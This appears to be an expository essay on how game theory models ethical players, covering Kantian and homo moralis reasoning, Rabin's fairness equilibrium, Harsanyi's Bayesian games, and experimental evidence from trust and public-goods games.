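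Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, distinguishes universalising from magical thinking. A magical thinker believes the other player is more likely to cooperate if she does. Someone who universalises values doing what would turn out well if everyone did it, but her own choice doesn't change her estimate of what the other player will do. The homo moralis formula fits either person, since its parameter k can be the weight she puts on universalising or the probability she gives to the other player copying her. One could tell them apart by offering a bet on the other player's choice, because only the magical thinker would bet more readily on cooperation after deciding to cooperate herself.

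Superrationality needs a separate defence, because a superrational player does treat the two choices as linked. Fourny argues that the link comes from two people applying the same logic to the same assumptions, so it isn't supernatural. This defence works only if they reason alike, which is a lot to assume about a stranger.

Universalising can also be unhelpful to the people one actually meets. Alger and Weibull discuss an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them. Two people each choose action A or B. If they choose different actions, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get 0. In a certain country everyone chooses A, so everyone gets 0. A selfish visitor chooses B, which gives her 1 and her host 2. A visitor with k = 1 chooses the strategy that would be best if both used it, which is to pick each action half the time. She gets ½ on average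 and her host gets 1, so the hosts would rather meet the selfish visitor.

The answer can also depend on what the actions are called. In a game of Salonia's, two players each choose left, middle or right. Both get 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise both get nothing. A player who asks what would happen if both chose the same action will choose left. But if we swap the names "middle" and "right" for one of the players, all three matching pairs give both players 1, so this reasoning no longer favours left. Salonia's solution is for each player to imagine the other making an equal sacrifice, rather than choosing the action with the same name.

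Istrate adds two practical problems. One is that several common actions may be equally good, so two perfectly Kantian players can fail to meet even when their ethics are common knowledge. If two people can meet at any of ten equally good places and each picks one at random, they meet only a tenth of the time. With three people, all three meet only one time in a hundred.

The other problem is that the best common strategy can be hard to compute, because it is sometimes random. In a puzzle of Hofstadter's, 20 people may each submit their name for a prize, and someone wins only if nobody else submits theirs. If everyone submits or nobody does, nobody wins. The best common strategy is for each to submit with probability 1/20, which produces a winner about 38% of the time. This case is easy to work out, but Istrate proved that finding the best common random strategy in general is NP-hard, even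 for symmetric games with two players. A fast method for all such games would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof uses a game about a network of acquaintances. Each player names a person, and both get 1 if the two people they name know each other, and 0 otherwise. The best common strategy is to pick at random from the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If that group has m members, each player's expected payoff is 1 − 1/m. Computing this payoff therefore reveals the size of the largest such group, which is known to be hard to find. This difficulty doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, but it counts against Kantian equilibrium as a general account of how people or machines decide.

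### Fairness equilibrium

In the economist Matthew Rabin's model, people help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind, and they do less of both as it becomes more expensive. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, gives each player the utility

(material payoff) + (kindness she expects from him) × (1 + her kindness to him).

Being kind raises her utility if she expects kindness, but lowers it if she expects unkindness, because the first factor is then negative.

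Rabin measures her kindness by comparing his payoff with the midpoint between his best and worst payoffs among the efficient results she could bring about, given what she expects him to do. Her kindness is his payoff minus that midpoint, divided by the difference between the most and the least she could give him. In the prisoner's dilemma, if she expects him to cooperate, she can give him 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The midpoint is 1.5, so cooperating has a kindness of ½ and defecting −½. If she expects him to defect, she can give him 4 or 1, and the kindness values are the same.

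Stakes matter in this model, so multiply all the material payoffs by a number X. Her utilities are then:

| | She expects cooperation | She expects defection |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 3X + ¾ | −¾ |
| **She defects** | 4X + ¼ | X − ¼ |

She defects at any stakes if she expects defection, but if she expects cooperation, she cooperates as long as X is at most ½. A fairness equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each player maximises this utility and all their beliefs about each other are correct. Mutual defection is always a fairness equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is another when the stakes are low enough. At X = 1, mutual defection is the only one, but Rabin doesn't fix the units for payoffs, so the exact cut-off means little.

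If she is unsure what he will do, she cooperates when she thinks the probability that he will cooperate is at least ½ + X. At X = 0.1, she needs to be at least 60% sure that he will.

In Rabin's model, a player's payoff depends partly on her beliefs. A player with ordinary altruistic preferences would either always give up 1 point to give the other 3 or always refuse, because the trade in this game is the same whether the other cooperates or defects. Rabin's player accepts the trade if she expects the other to cooperate, but not if she expects defection. She also cares about the other player's motives, so if player 2 can only cooperate, player 1 feels no gratitude and defects.

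In some games, a player in Rabin's model also needs a belief about the other player's beliefs. The parking game is an example, though Rabin's model is for players who move at the same time, so we have to treat player 2 as choosing his plan in advance. Suppose player 1 moves aside because she expects him to pass. She expects to gain a point, so her kindness on Rabin's measure is 0. Player 2 has no kindness to repay, so he steals. If he thought she had expected him to steal, he would see moving aside as a sacrifice, and he would pass if X were at most ¼. But then her expectation would have been wrong, so this isn't an equilibrium either. In the only fairness equilibrium without randomising, player 1 waits, as she would if both players were selfish. Rabin's players repay generosity but not the trust that Letchford and colleagues' floors protect.

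Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, questions the equilibrium test itself. The test checks whether mutual cooperation is stable by considering what a player would get by defecting while everyone's beliefs stay the same. Beckmann argues that such hypothetical deviations don't fit with payoffs that depend on beliefs. If a player defected, the other player's belief that she would cooperate would indeed be false, whereas the equilibrium requires correct beliefs. But the test still makes sense, because a player tempted to cheat knows what the other expects and considers doing something else.

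### Conditional and unconditional ethical players

The four concepts compare as follows in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1:

| Player | What she maximises | What she does | What she must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superrational** | Her own payoff, if both must choose alike | Cooperates | The other reasons exactly as she does |
| **Kantian** (Roemer) | Her own payoff, if everyone took the same action | Cooperates | Nothing to find the action, but she needs trust to have good reason to take it |
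| **Homo moralis** | A mix of her actual payoff and her payoff if both acted alike | Cooperates if k ≥ 1/3 | Nothing in this game |
| **Fair player** (Rabin) | Her own payoff plus returned kindness | Defects, but cooperates at half the stakes or less if she expects cooperation | What the other will do and, in some games, what he expects |

Only superrationality assumes common knowledge of how the players reason. Fairness equilibrium comes close because it requires correct beliefs at every level, but those beliefs are about what the players will do in this game, not about their characters.

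Homo moralis with k of at least 1/3 is an unconditional ethical player in this game, and Rabin's player is a conditional one when the stakes are low. These labels depend on the game as well as the player. A player with k = 0.4 cooperates unconditionally when a lone cooperator gets 0, but when a lone cooperator gets −1, she needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other player will cooperate. Knowing that someone is moral, or even how moral, is therefore not enough to tell whether she will cooperate with a stranger.

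Roemer allows for both kinds of player. A conditional Kantian takes the Kantian action only if the share of others who take it reaches some threshold. For someone who recycles once half the neighbourhood does, the threshold is one half. An unconditional Kantian has a threshold of zero, and a selfish player never takes the Kantian action.

Differences in these thresholds can decide what a whole group does. Suppose ten workers are on strike, and one of them is selfish and goes back to work. The other nine are conditional. The most cautious will strike only if nine others do, the next only if eight others do, and so on down to one who needs a single companion. When the selfish worker leaves, the most cautious sees only eight others on strike and leaves too. The next then sees only seven and leaves, and so on until nobody is on strike. Nine unconditional workers would all have stayed on strike.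 Roemer notes that a strike of conditional Kantians can unravel in this way from full participation, but not from a stable level, where the share of people taking part is large enough to keep them all in.

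## How do models let nature decide who is ethical?

Suppose player 1 in the parking game thinks there is an 80% chance that player 2 is ethical. To decide whether to move aside, she needs a model that includes her doubt. Economists usually model such doubt by treating each player's character as the result of a lottery that nature holds before the game begins.

John Harsanyi devised this method to avoid an infinite regress of beliefs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) considers two players who don't know each other's payoffs. Player 1's choice depends on what she thinks player 2's payoffs are. It also depends on what she thinks he believes about hers, on what she thinks he believes she believes about his, and so on without end. A model that gave a probability to every belief about a belief would be extremely cumbersome, so Harsanyi used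 one probability distribution instead.

### The construction

1. List the types that each player could be. A type covers everything relevant that only this player knows, including their payoffs and their information about the others.
2. Give every combination of types a probability. This distribution is the prior, and all the players know it.
3. Nature draws one combination.
4. Each player learns their own type but not the others'.
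5. The players play the game. A strategy is now a plan that gives an action for each type the player could have been.

A player's plan covers every type she might be, even though she already knows her own, because the other player doesn't know her type and has to consider what each type would do.

The players began with incomplete information, so they didn't know all the rules of the game, such as each other's payoffs. In the new game they know all the rules but not the result of a chance event, like poker players who can't see each other's cards. Nobody has to believe that the chance event really happened. Harsanyi also describes the players as random draws from a population of mixed types, which suits the parking game because player 2 is whoever happened to pull up behind.

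The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium of the new game. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that any such equilibrium gives what he called a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game. In a Bayesian equilibrium, no type of any player can raise its expected payoff by changing its action, given the prior and the other players' strategies.

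### The parking game

Let p be the probability that player 2 is ethical. An ethical player 2 passes and a selfish one steals, so moving aside gives player 1 a payoff of 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or 4p on average. Waiting gives her 3, so she should move aside if p is at least 3/4. This is her trust threshold, the lowest value of p at which trusting is worthwhile. For example, she moves aside if p is 80%, because her average payoff is then 3.2, but waits if p is 70%, because it would be only 2.8.

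Below the threshold, two ethical drivers end up at (3, 0), although both would have preferred (4, 1) and player 2 would have passed. Player 1's own ethics don't prevent this, because her rule forbids betraying trust but doesn't require her to trust anyone.

The same calculation works for any game in which one player decides whether to trust and the other then decides whether to honour that trust:

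threshold = (payoff from not trusting − payoff if betrayed) ÷ (payoff if trust is honoured − payoff if betrayed)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help to bring in the whole harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects her neighbour to have no reason to help her once she has helped him. So she doesn't help, he doesn't either, and both lose part of their crop. Suppose the farmers have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and she thinks he will return her help with probability p. Helping is then worth 3p and not helping is worth 1, so her threshold is 1/3. She needs much less confidence than the driver, because she risks 1 point to gain 2, while the driver risks 3 to gain 1.

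### Learning from a move

Player 1 has to make her decision in the parking game before player 2 does anything. In longer games, players can learn about each other as they go, using Bayes' rule:

probability of ethical after a move = (prior probability of ethical × chance that an ethical player makes the move) ÷ (overall chance of the move)

In the four-move centipede game described earlier, stopping gives (1, 0) at move 1, (0, 2) at move 2, (3, 1) at move 3 and (2, 4) at move 4, and the players get (5, 3) if nobody stops. Suppose player 1 is selfish and player 2 is ethical with probability 0.2. An ethical player 2 never stops.

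A selfish player 2 would like to reach move 4, where he can take 4 points. If selfish players always stopped at move 2, anyone who continued would have to be ethical. Player 1 would then continue at move 3, so a selfish player 2 would gain by continuing too. But if selfish players always continued at move 2, player 1 would learn nothing from it and would stop at move 3, because continuing would be worth only 2.6 to her. A selfish player 2 would then get 1 instead of the 2 he could have taken at move 2.

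In equilibrium, a selfish player 2 therefore continues half the time. Player 2 continues in 60% of all games (he is ethical in 20% and selfish in 40%), so when he continues, player 1 believes he is ethical with probability 1/3. That makes stopping and continuing equally good for her at move 3. She continues a third of the time, which makes stopping and continuing equally good for a selfish player 2 at move 2.

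Player 1 expects 1.8 from continuing at move 1 and 1 from stopping. She continues at move 1 as long as the prior probability that player 2 is ethical is above 1/9. A few ethical players give the selfish ones a reason to imitate them, and this effect grows when players meet repeatedly.

Bayes' rule doesn't work after a move that nobody was expected to make, because the move had zero probability. The theory then lets players believe almost anything, so one game can have very different equilibria.

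### The prisoner's dilemma

Now let Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma. Either may be selfish. An ethical player here is conditional, and loses g in utility by exploiting someone who cooperates. If Ann is ethical, her utility is:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Ann defects** | 4 − g | 1 |

Suppose that Bob is ethical with probability q, and that ethical players cooperate and selfish ones defect. Cooperating is worth 3q to Ann, and defecting is worth (4 − g)q + (1 − q). Defecting always gains her 1 point, but she loses g points if Bob cooperates, which happens with probability q, so cooperating is best if q is at least 1/g. With g = 2, she needs to think it at least 50% likely that Bob is ethical. With g = 5, 20% is enough. If g is less than 1, she defects even if she is certain that he is ethical.

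Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the values of g and q, because an ethical player feels no guilt about defecting against someone who defects. The threshold therefore applies to the probability that Bob will cooperate, which is lower than q if ethical players sometimes defect. With g = 2 and q = 0.8, Ann cooperates only if she thinks an ethical Bob is at least 62.5% likely to cooperate.

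Ethical players do better in the cooperative equilibrium than under mutual defection only if q is above 1/3, because cooperation gives them 3q and mutual defection gives them 1. When g = 5 and q = 0.25, ethical players can sustain cooperation, but each gets 0.75 on average, while the selfish players get 1.75. An ethical player who defected alone would get only 0.5 after subtracting her guilt, so she keeps cooperating even though she would get 1 if everyone defected.

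Unconditional ethical players cooperate whatever q is, and selfish players defect whatever q is, so a mix of these two types has the same equilibrium under every prior. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) looks for games with this property more generally. It also models a prisoner's dilemma in which a player's type is how much they care about others. A designer who could create a game with this property could predict what each type will do without knowing how many people are ethical, though the players' average payoffs would still depend on that number.

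### What must still be common knowledge

Harsanyi's construction lets players be unsure of each other's types, but it assumes that the prior and the list of types are common knowledge. This is still the usual assumption. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), for example, defines a Bayesian game as one in which types come from a known distribution and the description of the game is common knowledge. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) explains that the commonly known distribution ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

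So "everyone is ethical, and this is common knowledge" becomes "80% of people are ethical, and this is common knowledge". The new assumption is easier to believe, though people rarely know such a figure, let alone know that everyone else knows it.

This matters more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the parking game, where player 1 needs only her own estimate of p. In the prisoner's dilemma, an ethical Ann's choice also depends on how likely Bob thinks she is to be ethical, and on what he thinks her estimate is.

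A longer list of types can include some of this doubt. In one of Harsanyi's examples, two competing firms are unsure about each other's costs and about how much the other knows. Nature makes four draws, two for the firms' costs and finances and two for what each firm finds out about the other. Similarly, Bob's possible types could include "ethical and trusting" and "ethical and wary". But the probabilities of these new types must be common knowledge, and modelling doubt about them would require an even longer list.

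A type missing from the model has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the player does. If Ann considers only ethical and selfish types, she will mistake a spiteful act for a selfish one and wrongly expect the person to stop once it no longer benefits them.

### Where the prior comes from, and what happens when priors differ

Harsanyi suggests treating a player's probabilities as estimates of real frequencies. On that view, p should be the share of ethical people in the population from which player 2 comes. Even with perfect data, player 1 would have to choose which population to use, because drivers in general, drivers in this town and drivers who are late for work may behave differently.

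Harsanyi mostly assumes that the players' beliefs all derive from one prior and differ only because the players have different information. He later extends the theory to beliefs that cannot be derived from a single prior. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2016), in *Incomplete-Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, argue that a shared prior fits experiments badly. When an experimenter pairs strangers at random, a player can infer nothing about her partner from her own type, so if everyone knew the true mix of types, everyone would have the same expectations. In experiments, however, expectations vary widely. Their models let each player have her own estimate of the mix, though the range of possible estimates is still common knowledge.

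The parking game is easy to solve with personal estimates. Each player 1 moves aside if her own p is at least 3/4. Suppose 60% of them are that confident, but only half of all drivers are ethical. Then 30% of encounters end with payoffs (4, 1), 30% with (0, 3) and 40% with (3, 0). The confident drivers average 2 points, but each would have got 3 by waiting.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the less trusting player can decide the result for both. Suppose Ann and Bob are both ethical with g = 2, but Ann thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob is ethical, while Bob thinks there is only a 40% chance that Ann is. Bob defects because 40% is below his threshold. If Ann knows his estimate, she defects too, although her own estimate is high enough for her to cooperate. If she wrongly assumes that he shares her estimate, she cooperates while he defects, and she gets 0 even though he is ethical.

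### Why the 2008 procedure does not carry over

Letchford and colleagues' procedure doesn't cover games with hidden types. If we add nature's move to the parking game anyway and use the players' expected payoffs as floors, the procedure may never stop.

When p = 0.8, the selfish solution is (3, 0), so an ethical player 2 has to pass, and player 1 moves aside. Her expected payoff is 3.2, and player 2's is 1.4, because he gets 1 if ethical and 3 if selfish. If these payoffs are the floors, an ethical player 2 who passes gets 1, which is below his floor. He is then free to steal, so player 1 waits, the solution returns to (3, 0), and the cycle repeats.

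Giving each type of player 2 a separate floor can fix this. An ethical player 2 then has a floor of 1, which passing meets, so the procedure stops with player 1 moving aside. At p = 0.7, however, it stops at (3, 0), because moving aside would put player 1's expected payoff below 3.

The rule about what player 2 owes is harder to repair. In the version of the trust game where he can return only multiples of $100, an ethical player 2 returns $200 after a full gift, because player 1 could have had $150 by giving half. If he may be selfish, giving half brings her $150 with probability p and $50 otherwise. At p = 0.4 that averages $90, so her best alternative was to keep her $100, and returning $100 would match that.

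But player 1 wouldn't give player 2 everything at p = 0.4 if ethical players returned only $100, because she would get back only $40 on average. For her to break even, ethical players would have to return $250, because selfish ones return nothing. So an ethical player 2 might owe $100, which restores what this particular person gave up, or $250, which makes trusting worthwhile for people in her position. When everyone is ethical, both standards require $150, which he has to round up to $200, but they differ when some players are selfish, and the 2008 procedure provides no way to choose between them.

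### Is it betrayal if she knew the risk?

Player 1 in the parking game might move aside knowing that one driver in five would steal the spot. Some would say that stealing it is then no betrayal, or at least a lesser one, because she chose a gamble worth 3.2 over a certain 3 and had allowed for this loss. On this view, she has no more complaint against the driver who steals the spot than a losing gambler has against the winner.

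Others would say it is still a betrayal, because the risk she took was that someone would wrong her. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked knows it may be taken, but whoever takes it is still a thief. Conitzer and colleagues describe the victim of a betrayal as knowingly giving the other person the chance to benefit them both, and this description also fits a player who knows the odds.

The second answer is more convincing here. Her gamble was reasonable only because four drivers in five would refuse to steal the spot. If ethical drivers felt free to steal from anyone who had weighed the risk, they would all steal, and she would gain nothing by moving aside. Her awareness of the risk could still affect how much he owes her, as in the trust game.

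Attanasi and colleagues' models of guilt give some support to both answers. In Attanasi and colleagues' version of the trust game, player 1 can end a partnership, which gives both players 1, or continue it. If she continues, player 2 can share (2, 2) or take everything (0, 4). Let α be the probability she gives to his sharing. She then expects 2α from continuing, and if he takes everything, she is disappointed by that amount. Player 2 dislikes disappointing her, and his utility from taking everything is

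4 − 2αθ,

where θ is his sensitivity to guilt. Sharing gives him 2, so he shares if αθ is greater than 1. He has to estimate α, since he can't see her expectations.

In this model, player 2 does feel less guilt towards someone who expected less of him. But a selfish player 1 continues only if α is at least 1/2, so when she continues, he can infer that she expected at least this much. A player 2 with θ above 2 therefore always shares with her, and one with θ below 1 always takes everything. If θ is between 1 and 2, his choice depends on how much trust he thinks she had. In the parking game, player 2 can similarly infer that she thought he would pass with a probability of at least 3/4. She therefore expected at least 3 points, and will get none if he doesn't pass.

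### When guilt and trust fail to meet

In one of Attanasi and colleagues' examples, θ is either below 1 or above 2, and player 1s disagree about the probability that it is above 2. Those who put this probability above 1/2 continue. If player 2 initially considers every estimate from 0 to 1 equally likely, his average guess about α rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when he sees player 1 continue.

An equilibrium without trust also always exists, even if player 2 is highly prone to guilt. If player 2 expects nobody to continue, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what he should believe about a player 1 who does. He may conclude that she continued by mistake and expected nothing from him. He then feels no guilt and takes everything, so player 1 is right to end the partnership.

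The results are stranger if player 1 can also feel guilt, which here means not wanting to disappoint the other player. She might continue because she thinks player 2 hopes she will. In one equilibrium, every guilt-prone player 1 continues for this reason, even though she expects to get nothing. Every player 2 then takes everything. Even the guilt-prone ones do, because they know that she expected nothing and won't be disappointed. So two guilt-prone players end at (0, 4).

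Some evidence suggests that people doubt what trust reveals about the truster's expectations. Attanasi and colleagues cite an experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg in which trusting made sense for a selfish first player only if she put the probability of good treatment at or above a certain level. In two versions of the game, only 42% and 31% of second players thought that the people who trusted them had expectations above that level.

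A later experiment tested what happens when types are no longer private. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, had 160 pairs play the partnership game for euros. They asked each second player how much he or she would pay back at each of eleven levels of the first player's expectations, and used the answers to estimate the second player's sensitivity to guilt. In half of the pairs, both players saw these answers before playing again, and each knew that the other had seen them.

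Thirty-five of the first players in that half had a partner whose answers showed high guilt. After disclosure, 17 of them switched to continuing the partnership and 3 switched to ending it. Among their partners, 12 switched to sharing and 6 switched away from it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disclosure thus mainly changed the behaviour of the person deciding whether to trust, as the parking game would suggest, because player 2 already knows his own type and only player 1 has to learn it.

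### Levine's model of altruism and spite

In the guilt models, player 2 cares about what player 1 expected. In Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, people care about what sort of person they are facing. Each player has a private degree of altruism, a, between −1 and 1. Negative values mean spite. Nature draws these values from a distribution that is common knowledge, and a player's utility is

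(her money) + w × (the other player's money), where w = (a + λb) ÷ (1 + λ).

Here b is the altruism she expects in the other player, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much that matters to her. Since players respond to each other's character, every move is also evidence about the person who makes it.

Levine fitted the model to the ultimatum game, in which one player demands part of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Ordinary altruism, with λ = 0, can't explain the results. Levine divided people into altruistic, normal and spiteful types, and inferred from the refusals that normal players were indifferent between accepting and rejecting a demand for $7. Accepting would give them $3 and the other player $7, so 3 + 7a = 0 and a is −3/7. But players that spiteful should prefer demanding $7, worth 3.71 to them after allowing for refusals, to the $6 that normal players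 actually demanded, worth 3.43. With λ = 0.45 the model can explain both the refusals and the demands, because players treat a large demand as a sign of spite, and even mildly spiteful players will refuse it.

Levine then used the centipede game to estimate the altruists' value of a at 0.29, and tested the model on the earlier moves of that game. According to this model, players' choices fell short of the best ones by an average of 1.5 cents per game, compared with 14.5 cents according to the model in which everyone is selfish. The model did less well on contributions to a common pool. It implies that people give everything or nothing, but most contributors gave part of what they had. The model also has several equilibria. With the fitted values, for example, the ultimatum game has one equilibrium in which everyone demands $7 and another in which everyone demands $8.

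Levine's altruists would not cooperate in either game used here. In the parking game, passing costs player 2 two points and gives player 1 four, so he passes only if w is at least 1/2. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma costs 1 point and gives the other player 3, so it requires a w of at least 1/3. The highest w in Levine's fitted population is 0.29, for an altruist who is sure of facing another altruist. Such a person would give up $1 to give someone $3.50, but not to give them $3. If nature drew player 2 from this population, he would have a 28% chance of being an altruist, but player 1 should still put the chance of his passing at zero.

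## How many players are ethical, and is a player's type fixed?

Player 1 in the parking game should move aside if at least three in four of the drivers who might be behind her would pass. Models in which nature draws the players' types take such proportions as given. Most of the evidence on them comes from experiments in which anonymous strangers play for money.

### What people do in trust games

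EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary for students, describes the trust game experiment that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995. Both players in each of the 32 pairs started with $10. Nobody, including the experimenters, could tell who had made which decision, so players' choices couldn't affect their reputations or get them punished.

Selfish players would have sent nothing, but 30 of the 32 player 1s sent something. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.56, so they lost a little money by trusting. Of the 28 player 2s whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $0 or $1, and another 12 returned more than their partners had sent.

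If we count only the second group as ethical, the share is 43%. That would be enough for Hume's farmer, whose threshold is 1/3, but not for the driver, who needs 3/4. The comparison is rough because the sample is tiny and the temptations differ.

Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of what the earlier players had done. Player 1s sent about as much as before ($5.36 on average), but they got back $6.46. Only 6 of the 24 player 2s who received more than a token amount returned $0 or $1. The increase in returns could be due to chance (p = 0.1). If the increase is real, telling people how earlier players had behaved made more of them trustworthy.

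Later samples are much larger. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, combined 162 replications that had more than 23,000 participants in total. On average, player 1s sent 50% of their money and player 2s returned 37% of what they could, according to *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024). Kovacs and colleagues also ran the game with 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the US, in samples chosen to represent each country's adults. Player 1s sent 60% and player 2s returned 34%, with fairly small differences between countries.

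In that version player 2 also started with 10 units of money, so if player 1 sent 5 of her 10, he had 25. If he returned 34% of that, she would get back 8.5. Trust was therefore profitable on average, but the average doesn't give the probability needed for a model, because it would be about the same whether everyone returned a third or a third of people returned everything and the rest nothing.

### How people respond to what others give

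Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, designed an experiment that sorts people by the rule they follow. They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid each member 0.4 tokens, so giving one cost the giver 0.6 and brought the group 1.6 in total. The game is like a prisoner's dilemma with four players and many levels of cooperation.

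Each student chose a single contribution without knowing what the others would give. Each also filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The experimenters then picked one member of each group at random, applied that member's table, and used the single contributions of the other three, so any row of the table could cost a student real money. Because the table covers every possible average, it shows a student's rule for responding to others' contributions, regardless of what the student expects them to give.

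Half of the students (22) gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen wrote zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and gave less beyond that. Of the other three, one gave a single token in every row. This group contained many conditional ethical players and almost no unconditional ones. Even the conditional ones favoured themselves a little, since only 12% of their entries were higher than what the others gave.

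Some of this may be confusion. When people fill in such tables while playing with computers, so that nobody else gains from what they give, about half still appear to be conditional cooperators. All 44 students had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs, but people who understand the payoffs may still treat a computer like a person.

The overall pattern has held up in replications, though the exact mix of types varies. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent and unconditional cooperation was very rare. A Russian replication by Herrmann and Thöni, listed in FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different distribution of the other types.

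If about half of all players are conditional cooperators, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with guilt is possible only when g, the utility a player loses by exploiting a cooperator, is at least 2.

### What people expect of others

A conditional player's choice depends on her rule and on what she expects others to do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured both. They had 140 students fill in the same tables and play ten rounds of the game, with new groups each round. In every round, the students also guessed the others' average contribution and earned a little extra for a close guess. Based on their tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders.

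Contributions averaged 8 tokens in the first round and fell by about 0.6 per round. In nearly every round, students expected more than the others gave, and lowered their expectations only gradually. By Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates, someone who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round.

Contributions declined mainly because most people give somewhat less than they expect from others, not because of the expectations themselves. In a simulation where players updated their expectations as the students did but gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed stable. They fell when the simulated players used the students' own tables. Such a decline happens even without free riders, though they speed it up.

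*The Challenge of Flexible Intelligence for Models of Human Behavior*, by McCubbins, Turner and Weller, reports an experiment in which 180 people played a trust game in both roles and earned $3 for each correct guess about their partner. As player 1, 100 of them sent money, and 20 of these expected to get nothing back, so they can't have sent it as an investment. When guessing how much someone else would send, 109 of the 180 named the amount they had sent themselves. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since 80 people had sent nothing. But if people do judge strangers by themselves, ethical players will overestimate the share of ethical players and selfish players will underestimate it, even when both face the same population.

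Kovacs and colleagues also found that the amount player 1s send is a poor measure of how much they expect back. Those who expected higher returns did send more, but the best predictor of what they sent was how much they gave in a separate game in which the recipient could not return anything. This generosity explained 13% of the variation in the amounts sent. A researcher who read the transfers as estimates of other people's honesty would overstate how much player 1s trusted their partners.

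### Betrayal and bad luck

Other people demand better odds than the payoffs alone would justify. Harvard Magazine describes experiments in which Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser of Harvard had about a thousand people in several countries play a game with the same structure as the parking game.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each player 1 what percentage of the possible partners would have to be trustworthy before she would trust one of them. This trust threshold doesn't depend on how honest she thinks people are. In a second version of the game, chance determined the outcome instead of a partner.

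People typically wanted 50% to 80% of partners to be trustworthy before they would trust one. In the US, Switzerland and Brazil, this was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than the probability of a good result they required when chance decided the outcome. In Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, the gap was 30 to 40 points, and many people said they would trust only if everyone were trustworthy. Since the risk is the same in both versions, the gap suggests that people dislike being betrayed as well as losing money.

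We can add this dislike to the parking game by supposing that a stolen spot gives player 1 a payoff of −d instead of 0. Her threshold then becomes

(3 + d) ÷ (4 + d).

With d = 0, the threshold is 75%. A gap of 10 points would raise it to 85%, which corresponds to a d of about 2.7, and a gap of 20 points would raise it to 95%, which corresponds to a d of 16. When the threshold is already high, even a moderate gap means she minds betrayal far more than the loss of the spot. A gap of 30 points would put the threshold above 100%, so she would never move aside.

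A share of ethical drivers just high enough to make moving aside worthwhile in money may therefore be too low to persuade anyone to do it. A model should include the distribution of d among player 1s as well as the distribution of types among player 2s.

### The same person in different games

These experiments are useful to player 1 only if people who are ethical in one game tend to be ethical in another. McCubbins and colleagues tested this with three similar tasks. One hundred of their participants received money as player 2 in the trust game, and 62 returned some of it. Of those 62, 40 also gave money to a stranger who had sent them nothing, and 29 of those 40 also gave when the experimenters multiplied the gift by four. So only 29 of the 100 gave in all three tasks, although helping someone cost the least in the third.

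Some of those who stopped giving may have followed a consistent rule. A person who repays trust but feels no other obligation to strangers would return money in the first task and keep it in the others. That doesn't explain another result from McCubbins and colleagues. Ten people each decide whether to put $5 into a pot, and each gets $15 if all ten do. When participants chose first and then guessed how many others would contribute, 25% contributed. When they guessed first, 43% contributed, even though the payoffs and the information were the same.

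Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, varied the payoffs instead. They had 138 online workers and 152 students play eight versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing. Players saw no results until the end, so they could not adapt to their partners. In both groups, the share who cooperated only if player 1 had cooperated ranged from under 30% to 48% depending on the version, and more than 70% of people changed their strategy at least once.

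They changed in a predictable direction. People returned cooperation more often when defecting would have gained them less or hurt player 1 more. Suppose player 2 values a point for player 1 as much as w points of his own if player 1 has cooperated, and not at all if player 1 has defected. In four of the eight versions, defecting against a cooperator gains him 100 points and takes between 320 and 480 from player 1, so he cooperates if w is above a cut-off of between 0.21 and 0.31, depending on the version. In the other four, defecting gains him 300 points, and the cut-off is between 0.63 and 0.94. A player with a fixed w of 0.5 would therefore be a conditional cooperator in half of the versions and a free rider in the rest.

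Baader and colleagues tested this idea in a second experiment with 64 games. Only 12% of player 2s always took the larger payoff after player 1 had cooperated, and 6% always cooperated. Most of the others gave positive weight to player 1's payoff, though their choices also contained random variation. In a later version of the paper, Baader, Gächter and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation results from the way people's social preferences interact with a game's incentives, and is not a fixed trait.

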